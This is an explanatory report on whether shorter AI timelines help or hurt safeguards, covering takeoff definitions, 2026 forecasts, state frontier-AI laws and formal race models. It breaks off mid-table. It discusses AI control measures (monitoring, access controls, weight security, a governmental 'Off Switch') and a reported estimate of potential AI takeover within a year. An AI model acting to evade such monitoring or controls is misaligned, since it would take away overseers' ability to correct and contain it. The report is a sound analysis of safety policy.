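# Do shorter AI timelines make some safeguards easier?

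## What does "shorter timelines" mean, and shorter than what?

In AI safety, a *timeline* is the time from now until AI reaches some stated milestone. People call a timeline short when they expect the milestone within a few years and long when they expect it decades away. A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent or limit a catastrophe from AI. Most people who work on safeguards treat a short timeline as bad news, because researchers need time to run experiments, legislatures to pass laws, and companies to secure their systems against thieves. A minority argues that short timelines also have advantages, because if very powerful AI came soon, only a handful of companies could build it, fewer people would have to agree on restraint, and less spare computing power would be available for a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this argument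 in 2023.

### Timeline and takeoff

Two people can name the same year and disagree completely because they have different milestones in mind. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six milestones that people use, including a system with particular abilities, the moment when humans drop out of the loop in AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and everyone's death. For questions about safeguards, the natural milestone is AI that can fully automate AI research, since progress may no longer depend on the number of human researchers after that. In this report, "timeline" on its own means the time until that milestone.

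*Takeoff* is the period between full automation of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra traces the classic definition to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and finds it vague, since it is hard to say how "super" the intelligence has to be. Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in the physical world. If AI took over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year then brought.

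On the fast view, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and soon afterwards produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the same feedback loop takes years because machines must also automate the physical work behind AI, but even then Cotra expects the world to end up unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that many sceptics of AI risk expect no takeoff at all. The fast view has prominent believers. In September 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers that the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

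Timeline and takeoff are separate quantities, so together they make a grid. The dates below are only illustrations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AI research fully automated in 2027, AI far beyond human ability in 2033 | AI research fully automated in early 2027, AI far beyond human ability that autumn |
| **Long timeline** | AI research fully automated in 2045, AI far beyond human ability in 2051 | AI research fully automated in early 2045, AI far beyond human ability that autumn |

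The four cells may not be equally likely. Cotra thinks a slower takeoff probably goes with a longer timeline. If she is right, the case for welcoming short timelines is weaker, because it depends mostly on the upper left cell, where a short timeline comes with a slow takeoff. Whatever makes AI research easy enough to automate by 2027 may also make the next stage quick.

### Risks that grow with waiting

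*State risk* builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. While several countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, each year carries some chance of war, so the total risk is much higher over twenty years than over two. *Step risk* comes from a single transition, however long people waited for it. Handing AI research over to machines is one such step. The danger depends on whether the machines are trustworthy when the handover happens, so waiting until 2045 would reduce it only through what society did in the meantime.

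If the transition to AI ends the state risk, the chance of coming through both risks is (1 − *r*)^*T* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is the yearly state risk from everything other than AI, *T* is the number of years before the transition, and *p* is the step risk. A smaller *T* raises the first factor, which is an argument for having AI early. But *p* should fall as people prepare, and waiting another year improves the overall chance if it lowers *p* by more than roughly *r*. If *r* were 0.2 per cent (an invented figure), waiting three more years would add about 0.6 percentage points of cumulative state risk, and waiting eighteen more years would add about 3.5.

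One commenter on Josh Clymer's blog post *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023), which lists reasons on both sides, makes this comparison. The commenter roughly believes that shorter timelines add much more danger than everything other than AI poses, but would support speeding AI up if, for example, biological risks turned out to be much bigger.

AI also brings state risk. A slow takeoff gives people more time to learn, but it means years in which several companies hold dangerous systems that thieves might steal or that the companies might fail to control.

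### The forecasts, and the baseline

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. One milestone it forecasts is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think this will likely happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

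Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent.

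They then tried several methods. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the speedup that AI researchers report getting from AI in their work gives mid-2028. These dates are close together, but they depend largely on data about one company, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

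Others also revised their views that month, though not all went so far. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported on experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under".

The year's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution about any single date. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a lower milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,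 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and the jump came three months later. Most of the recent errors, though, have been forecasts of slower progress than actually occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

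This affects the main question because what counts as a "shorter" timeline has changed. Cotra recalls that a decade ago, people argued over whether advanced AI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Today even people who are fairly relaxed about the risk often say five or ten years. Someone who praised short timelines in 2015 was therefore recommending something different from what someone who praises them now is recommending.

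As of December 2026, arrival at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030 would remove three of the four remaining years, a severe loss for any safeguard that needs calendar time. The gains are harder to find, because many of the companies at the frontier, and the governments they face, are likely to be the same in 2030. The claimed advantages could be large if the comparison is with 2045, because eighteen years is enough time for new companies, new kinds of chip and a different balance of power between countries to emerge. A commenter under Clymer's post made this point about China, arguing that an early arrival that keeps Chinese companies out of the lead matters if the alternative is 30 years away, but not so much if it is ten.

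So the drawbacks of a shorter timeline already appear in the near comparison, while several of the benefits seem to require the distant one. Given current forecasts, the near comparison is the one that today's decisions affect. It could still support the optimists on some points, if capabilities spread within months or if companies add computing power fast enough to make a difference within three years.

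### Where the claim came from

In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued mainly for a gradual transition, which would give people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. He also wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, "many of us" at the company considered short timelines with slow takeoff the safest. Shorter timelines seemed more amenable to coordination. They also seemed likelier to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that is not yet used for AI (writers use the term in several senses). A slow takeoff would then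 give people more time to learn by experiment how to make the systems safe.

Clymer was responding to a post by Altman, and thought it odd that a community so sure that short timelines were bad had discussed the question so little. Clymer's arguments for speed were that it could avoid or delay a race with China and make takeoff smoother, and that the leading companies happened to take safety fairly seriously and might set an example for the rest. Clymer's argument against speed was that much safety research does not need powerful models and has to be done in sequence, because each result builds on the one before. The field of technical safety research was also growing by an estimated 28 per cent a year, so each year of delay would bring more people to the work.

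Clymer uses Altman's reasoning to argue for the opposite conclusion. Clymer argues that takeoff had already begun by early 2023, because models were good enough for useful experiments on deception, and that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should then want to slow progress. Clymer's position depended on the date, favoring a slowdown in 2023 but probably not going back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. Clymer was also unsure about a full five-year stop.

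The most careful version of the case came in June 2023 from Rose Hadshar and a co-author, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI. They set out to rebuild Altman's view so faithfully that he would recognise it, and they said that neither of them fully accepted it. "Continuous" in their title means without sudden jumps in ability, which is a different matter from how long takeoff lasts. The case has four steps:

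1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps.
2. Short timelines make a slow, continuous takeoff more likely.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so losing some of the second to gain some of the first can be a good trade.
4. People can in fact get through a short timeline with a slow takeoff safely.

On this account, a slow takeoff is safer because governments have time to respond and researchers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, which works badly if abilities jump. The drawback, on the same account, is that a slow takeoff probably involves more companies and a wider spread of powerful models, though a short timeline partly offsets this by keeping the lead with the existing Western firms.

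The argument depends mostly on its second step. The reasons given for that step are that in 2023 there were few leading companies, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk, and that AI development needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Another reason given is that overhang was plausibly lower then than it would be later. These are mostly observations about one year, and they can go out of date.

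The paper also concedes a point that the slogan about the safest quadrant leaves out. If takeoff were equally slow and continuous either way, a long timeline would be better in the abstract, because it offers the same time during takeoff and more time before it. The argument therefore supports short timelines only as a means to a slow takeoff. Anyone who rejects that link, as Cotra's guess that the two go in opposite directions would suggest, has no reason within this argument to prefer short timelines.

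The third step depends on how much a month during takeoff is worth compared with a month before it, and the comments under the post offer some guesses. One commenter supposes that a pause gains six months at today's level of AI but loses three months later, at a more dangerous level. On those numbers, the pause is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter estimates that time during takeoff is worth ten times as much as earlier time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Together, these figures would make the pause a mistake, but nobody in the discussion offers a measurement, and the conclusion would reverse if laying foundations early mattered most.

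The authors say they lack the technical expertise to judge the last step. It depends largely on how hard alignment is and on whether the leading companies would really slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous ability.

Other readers doubted the grid itself. A commenter under Clymer's post picked the opposite corner, long timelines with *fast* takeoff, arguing that a slow takeoff gives companies more time to deploy unsafe models under commercial pressure.

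### Three questions that look like one

People who argue about whether short timelines are good often answer different questions. One question is whether worlds in which powerful AI arrives early have safety advantages over worlds in which it arrives late. This is a question about correlation, and a forecaster could answer it without wanting to influence events.

Whether making AI arrive earlier would cause those advantages depends on how the acceleration happens. A company that spends heavily on computing power today uses up some of the overhang. A company that publishes a new training method also shortens the timeline, but it adds to the overhang by making idle chips more useful for AI. One of Clymer's commenters concluded that the smooth-takeoff argument favours faster progress only to the extent that spending drives it, and is compatible with asking companies to publish less.

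A commenter on the four-step post objects more bluntly that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. In the commenter's view, takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and companies can only speed it up. The commenter then defends acceleration with a calculation that assumes two equally likely worlds. In the harder one, acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero; in the easier one, it raises the chance from 5 per cent to 50. The average is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the jump from 5 to 50, which the commenter made up, so the calculation mainly shows what an advocate of speed has to establish.

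The remaining question is where a person's effort does the most good, which depends on both how great a danger is and how much anyone can reduce it. Someone may think early arrival is far more dangerous and still prepare for it first, because fewer people are ready for it or because a small group could still change the result. Expecting short timelines is also no reason to want them. Lifland and colleagues expect fully automated AI research in 2027, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and also rejects any plan that has no fallback if it takes longer.

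## Why would a shorter timeline be expected to weaken every safeguard at once?

The core of the case against short timelines is that everyone working on safeguards loses time at once. Researchers, auditors, security engineers, legislators and diplomats do different work, but they share a deadline that none of them sets. If full automation of AI research comes at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, they all lose three years.

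The strongest version of the argument includes the claim that more money cannot make up for the lost years, because some of the work has to happen in order. Suppose a safeguard takes *s* + *w*/*n* months, where *s* is the waiting time that nobody can shorten, *w* is the work that teams can share, and *n* is the number of teams. With invented figures of 18 months for *s* and 60 team-months for *w*, five teams finish in 30 months and twenty teams in 21, but no number of teams finishes in under 18. Five teams would therefore be enough if four years were left, but even a thousand could not finish in one year. Most real safeguards are still useful when half finished, so a shorter timeline rarely reduces their value that sharply.

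The safeguards also depend on one another. A law that requires audits does little until there are competent auditors, who need good tests, which researchers first have to invent. Under a short timeline, people have to start all this work at once and guess at the results of the earlier steps.

### What money cannot speed up

When researchers expect little time, they may have to give up safety approaches that take longer to develop. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore aim for "anytime" measures, which a company can quickly add to the way it already trains models. Other approaches might offer firmer theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether those will be ready in time. Researchers have to work out a theory, try it on a model, find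 the flaw and revise it. Because these steps happen in order, hiring more people mostly lets a field test more theories at once rather than finish each one sooner, though AI may eventually do part of the work.

**Testing and audit.** Testing is easier to divide among more people, since a company can pay fifty people to attack a model's defences instead of five. Shah and colleagues note that real attackers may try much harder than testers do, and propose giving testers extra advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences. Independent audit takes longer to build because it needs people who understand frontier models but have no stake in the companies that make them, and a new profession takes time to earn trust. Audits also happen at intervals, so if progress runs at twice its historical rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a yearly audit has to cover two years' worth of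 progress at the old pace.

Weights are the trained parameters of a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. One of DeepMind's aims is to limit how many people can access the weights on their own. This requires software that lets researchers do their normal work without handling the weights directly, which Shah and colleagues would then harden against attack. Money speeds up both steps, but the software still has to be built before it can be hardened. Spending probably improves security more than it improves most safeguards, but delay is very harmful because a company cannot take back a stolen copy.

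Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He worries that even the early responses of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. Legislators can shorten their procedures when they want to, but the rest of the delay comes from having to learn about the risks. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. More hearings would not have helped much, because the models that could have supplied the evidence did not exist yet.

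**International agreement.** In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, before anyone decides to use it. Countries would need a shared understanding of the risk, ways to monitor specialised chips, and emergency plans. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects catastrophe by default, list about 400 open research questions across this and other scenarios. Governments can fund the research, but rivals also have to come to trust each other's promises, which is hard to speed up.

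A halt would also give every other safeguard more time. Barnett and Scher think the world might need decades of research before it could safely resume development. If a short timeline rules out the agreement, it also removes the most direct way to make up for the lost years.

**Public adaptation.** On jobs, Amodei proposes wage insurance, retraining grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These measures are largely meant to slow job losses while society works out what people will do and how they will find purpose, which Amodei thinks policy cannot settle directly. Adaptation also includes new medical treatments, which are part of the defence against engineered diseases. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. Amodei blames part of the delay on rules that assume most drugs fail, and would let AI simulation replace some of the tests.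 But doctors have to wait two years to learn whether a drug is still safe after two years, unless an early measurement reliably predicts the later result.

### Calendar time or steps of progress?

The best reply to these arguments is that some safeguards depend more on how many steps AI development takes than on how long those steps take. Shah and colleagues assume that general abilities should not jump as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually, which they call approximate continuity. If so, a company can test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. Five generations would give it five chances to learn, whether they took ten years or two. The plan explicitly does not depend on any limit to how fast AI progresses in calendar time.

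I would not say this rescues the safeguards inside AI companies completely.

Shah and colleagues warn that if AI speeds up its own development, people will have very little calendar time to notice problems and react. Two months of testing fits between models released a year apart but not a month apart. They propose letting AI do more of the safety work, which requires people to trust that AI enough to give it the work.

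The reply is even weaker outside the companies, because legislatures, treaty negotiators and the public do not work faster when AI progress speeds up. But evidence about the risks arrives with the models, so ten years before any dangerous model existed might have taught legislators little. The time between the first convincing evidence and the danger itself matters most for them, and a slow takeoff could preserve some of that time even on a short timeline.

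### State laws against the forecasts

Three American states have laws for frontier developers, and their start dates allow a rough test.

California took two attempts to pass a law on frontier AI. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. Its recommendations led to SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis calls "very light-touch". Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must report critical safety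 incidents within 15 days. The state's emergency services office runs a reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York took longer, with about eighteen months between the legislators' vote and the date the law's first duties take effect. Legislators approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only on 19 December, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moves the start date from 90 days after the act became law to 1 January 2027.

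The Illinois law, SB 315, goes furthest of the three. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that it was signed in July 2026 and that, unlike the other two, it requires yearly independent audits. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

| Date | What starts |
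|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California: published frameworks and incident reports |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois: incident reports within 72 hours and yearly disclosure statements |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois: published frameworks and yearly independent audits |
| 1 January 2029 | Illinois: deadline for the state's first report on incidents |

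Illinois's frameworks start later, but that matters little because California already requires large developers to publish them. Illinois's real addition is audits, and those come late. The earliest date that Lifland and colleagues calculate for a Superhuman AI Researcher is about a month after the New York law starts. Only their latest date, in mid-2028, leaves time for an audit, and even then there may not be time to act on its findings. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is even more worried, and in November he put a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, as Mowshowitz reports.

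The audit date looked more reasonable when Illinois chose it, a few months before those forecasts shortened. If the milestone comes at the end of 2030 instead, Illinois could have three rounds of audits before then and time to amend the law after the first.

The laws also have built-in delays. Their strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a company that grows very fast in 2027 might not face them until 2028. California's legislators dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes to the legislature once a year. All three states ask large developers for summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Those summaries are useful in a takeoff lasting years, but a developer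 might submit only one during a takeoff lasting four months.

Laws can take effect quickly. California went from signature to enforcement in three months, and New York chose to delay its law. A government that believed the short forecasts could move its dates forward, and a law that starts before the milestone would still apply after it. But stricter safeguards are harder to enact. The California committee notes that legislators removed audits from SB 53 even though they would not have started until 2030. Anthropic supported all three laws, but Amodei now considers transparency insufficient and proposes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. None of the three states has a start date for such a power.

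### When safeguards fail together

Shah and colleagues recommend defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons, but a shorter timeline gives them a shared reason to fail.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the world has four safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each fails with probability 0.2. There is a 0.3 chance that the timeline shortens, and then each safeguard's chance of failure rises to 0.6. Once the timeline is known, the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail is

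0.7 × 0.2⁴ + 0.3 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 per cent.

Averaged over both cases, each safeguard fails 32 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 0.32⁴, or about 1.0 per cent. The correct figure is 4.0 per cent, about four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the timeline shortens.

Suppose compression lowers one safeguard's chance of failure to 0.1, while the other three still rise to 0.6. The total then drops from 4.0 to about 0.8 per cent. If that safeguard instead stayed at 0.2, the total would still drop to 1.4 per cent. On these assumptions, finding one safeguard that compression does not weaken would greatly reduce the total chance of failure.

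The result changes if the world needs all four safeguards to hold.

| | Any one is enough: chance that all four fail | All are needed: chance that all four hold |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline does not shorten | 0.16% | 41% |
| Timeline shortens, all four weaken | 13% | 2.6% |
| Timeline shortens, one improves | 2.2% | 5.8% |

When all four safeguards are needed, the exception raises the chance of success on the short timeline only from 2.6 to 5.8 per cent, because the other three still fail too often.

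The table also shows that preparing for a short timeline is different from wanting one. Even if one safeguard improves and any one safeguard is enough, the short case is more than ten times as dangerous as the long one. To make the two equally safe, the improved safeguard would have to fail less than 1 per cent of the time. If all four are needed, improving one safeguard cannot make up the difference, because even if it never failed, the other three would all hold only 6.4 per cent of the time.

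Some safeguards can stand in for each other, while others are needed together. Shah and colleagues designed monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if training fails to produce a trustworthy model, so training and these controls back each other up. But a trustworthy model does not protect anyone from thieves who steal it and retrain it for an attack, so the world needs both good training and good security. An audit law likewise needs both auditors and tests that work. An advantage of short timelines therefore helps most when it strengthens a safeguard that can stand in for the ones that short timelines weaken, and much less when the others are still needed.

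## Do shorter timelines mean fewer frontier developers, and do fewer developers race less?

Advocates of short timelines expect that few companies would be at the frontier if advanced AI arrived early, and that a small group would race less recklessly than a large one. These are separate claims. The number of frontier developers might hardly depend on when advanced AI arrives, and three companies might race as recklessly as thirty.

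### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best a company has to be to count as one. On 26 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. The two had the same model score on Parekh's scoreboard, and their revenues were running at $81 billion and about $70 billion a year. Wider lists include four companies. OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, an overview in the Chinese trade press, lists Elon Musk's xAI instead of Meta. The two lists together name five companies, all American.

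Some of the five caught up only recently. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Meta and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, had closed the gap after a long time in the second tier. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a closely watched index of model ability.

Chinese companies are close too. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. Chinese models have reached the top five on broad leaderboards, but it is unclear whether one can take first place and hold it. Leaderboards rank only released models, though. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their unreleased models can do, so the leaders may be further ahead than the leaderboards show.

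The number of frontier developers has risen since 2023, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were usually named as the leaders. Hadshar's case for short timelines relied on the leaders being few and all Western. There are now about five American companies at the frontier, with Chinese companies close behind, so part of the advantage Hadshar described has already gone.

### What would add or remove competitors

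Rising costs keep newcomers out. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI was projected to burn $14 billion in 2026, and Anthropic pays SpaceX, which has competing models of its own, $1.25 billion a month for computing power in its data centres. Costs this high could eventually force out some of the current leaders too.

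On the other hand, most of the world's AI chips are outside the specialist AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, out of about 16 million worldwide. Google and Meta own much of the rest, but that still leaves many chips that could support a new competitor. Better training methods also make it cheaper to match any given level of ability, although the frontier advances in the meantime.

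Staff who leave a leading company can start a rival, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, March 2026) put Safe Superintelligence among five leading private AI companies. The ranking was for investors, so it mostly shows that a team with the right background can raise the money. Mergers reduce the number of frontier developers only if both companies are at the frontier. When xAI merged with SpaceX, the number of competitors stayed the same and xAI gained a richer parent company.

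Some companies may also delay their entry to learn from their rivals' experiments for free, as *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows.

Over a longer period, China's ability to make its own advanced chips could matter more than any of this. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to achieve this. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and China may no longer depend on foreign chips. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

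The note gives two sets of estimates:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate: China gains a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Second estimate: the US, not China, wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that nobody else can challenge it. Forethought calls the note rough, and these numbers are guesses. They also mostly concern the comparison between 2027 and 2035. If the US figure fell in a straight line from 95 per cent in 2027 to 80 per cent in 2035, it would be about 89 per cent in 2030, a drop of about six percentage points over three years. A Chinese lead would also not necessarily mean more competitors, since China could overtake several American companies that then drop out.

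The number of frontier developers probably changes little between 2027 and 2030, since Chinese firms or new startups might replace any company that rising costs force out. Even for 2045, it is hard to say whether there would be more of them.

### Why more teams might take more risks

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so cutting safety makes a team faster. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other.

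Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if that team wins. The gain and the cost balance when

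*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), as long as *μ* is smaller than *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. In a crowded race each team is unlikely to win, so it rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

But more teams do not always make disaster more likely. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. When skill matters far more than cutting corners (*μ* = 5, with *e* = 0.5), the formulas give a 3.0 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. When skill matters less (*μ* = 1), the chance rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five.

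If every team's capability is public, the risk depends on the gap between the best two teams. The leader can choose a safety level as high as that gap divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1, and still win. A close race between two companies can therefore be more dangerous than a crowded one with a clear leader. This is worrying if Parekh is right that the top two companies are level.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of safety is lost speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives companies limited resources to divide between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once someone builds it. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda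 explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a company that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The critical number also affects whether giving companies more resources helps. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies they can also make it safer, because each company can spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

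### How Gan's model works

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the race on a calendar. Gan's takeoff period starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over that period at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*),

where *K* is a company's computing power and *x* is the share it gives to capability research. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. The factor *φ*(*F*) grows tenfold during takeoff, since better AI speeds up research, and *K* doubles every six months whatever the company decides.

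Meanwhile the company learns how to make AI safe. Its safety knowledge *S* grows by *σ* = 0.086 a month if it gives 5 per cent of its compute to safety research, as Gan assumes. The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term in the brackets is the state risk of having a model with capability *F* in use. The second is the step risk of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Adding up *λ* over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

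A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer exposed to the state risk at that level. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month:

*V* = *H*′(*x*)/*τ*(*x*).

Here *H*′(*x*) is the hazard added by a small increase in the research share, and *τ*(*x*) is the time it saves. When companies put half their compute into capability research, one more percentage point ends takeoff 0.11 months sooner. *V* is then 8.3 per cent a month, so a month's delay would lower *H* by 0.083.

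What a company does about this depends on its payoff. In Gan's model it maximises

e^(−*H̄*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *Πp*),

where *H̄* is the average of the companies' cumulative hazards. The first factor is the chance that everyone survives. The second is a discount for finishing after *T* months, with *r* set at 0.25 per cent a month. The last is the value of the company, *B*, plus a commercial prize *Π* that it wins with probability *p*. A head start improves *p*. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^*κ*, and with Gan's *κ* of 0.075 a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.

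Because *H̄* is an average over *N* companies, one company that finishes a month sooner adds *V*/*N* to it. That increase threatens all *N* companies, so their combined loss is *V* times the value of one company's stake. The company that speeds up counts only its own loss, *V*/*N*. Its gain is *r* from finishing sooner plus *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* from better odds of the prize, where *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. So it accepts another month of delay only if

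*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The right-hand side is the company's hurdle, which for three companies is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, each company would count the whole hazard and none could improve its odds by hurrying. The hurdle would fall to *r*, which is 0.25 per cent a month.

| | Hurdle per month of delay | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
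|---|---|---|---|---|
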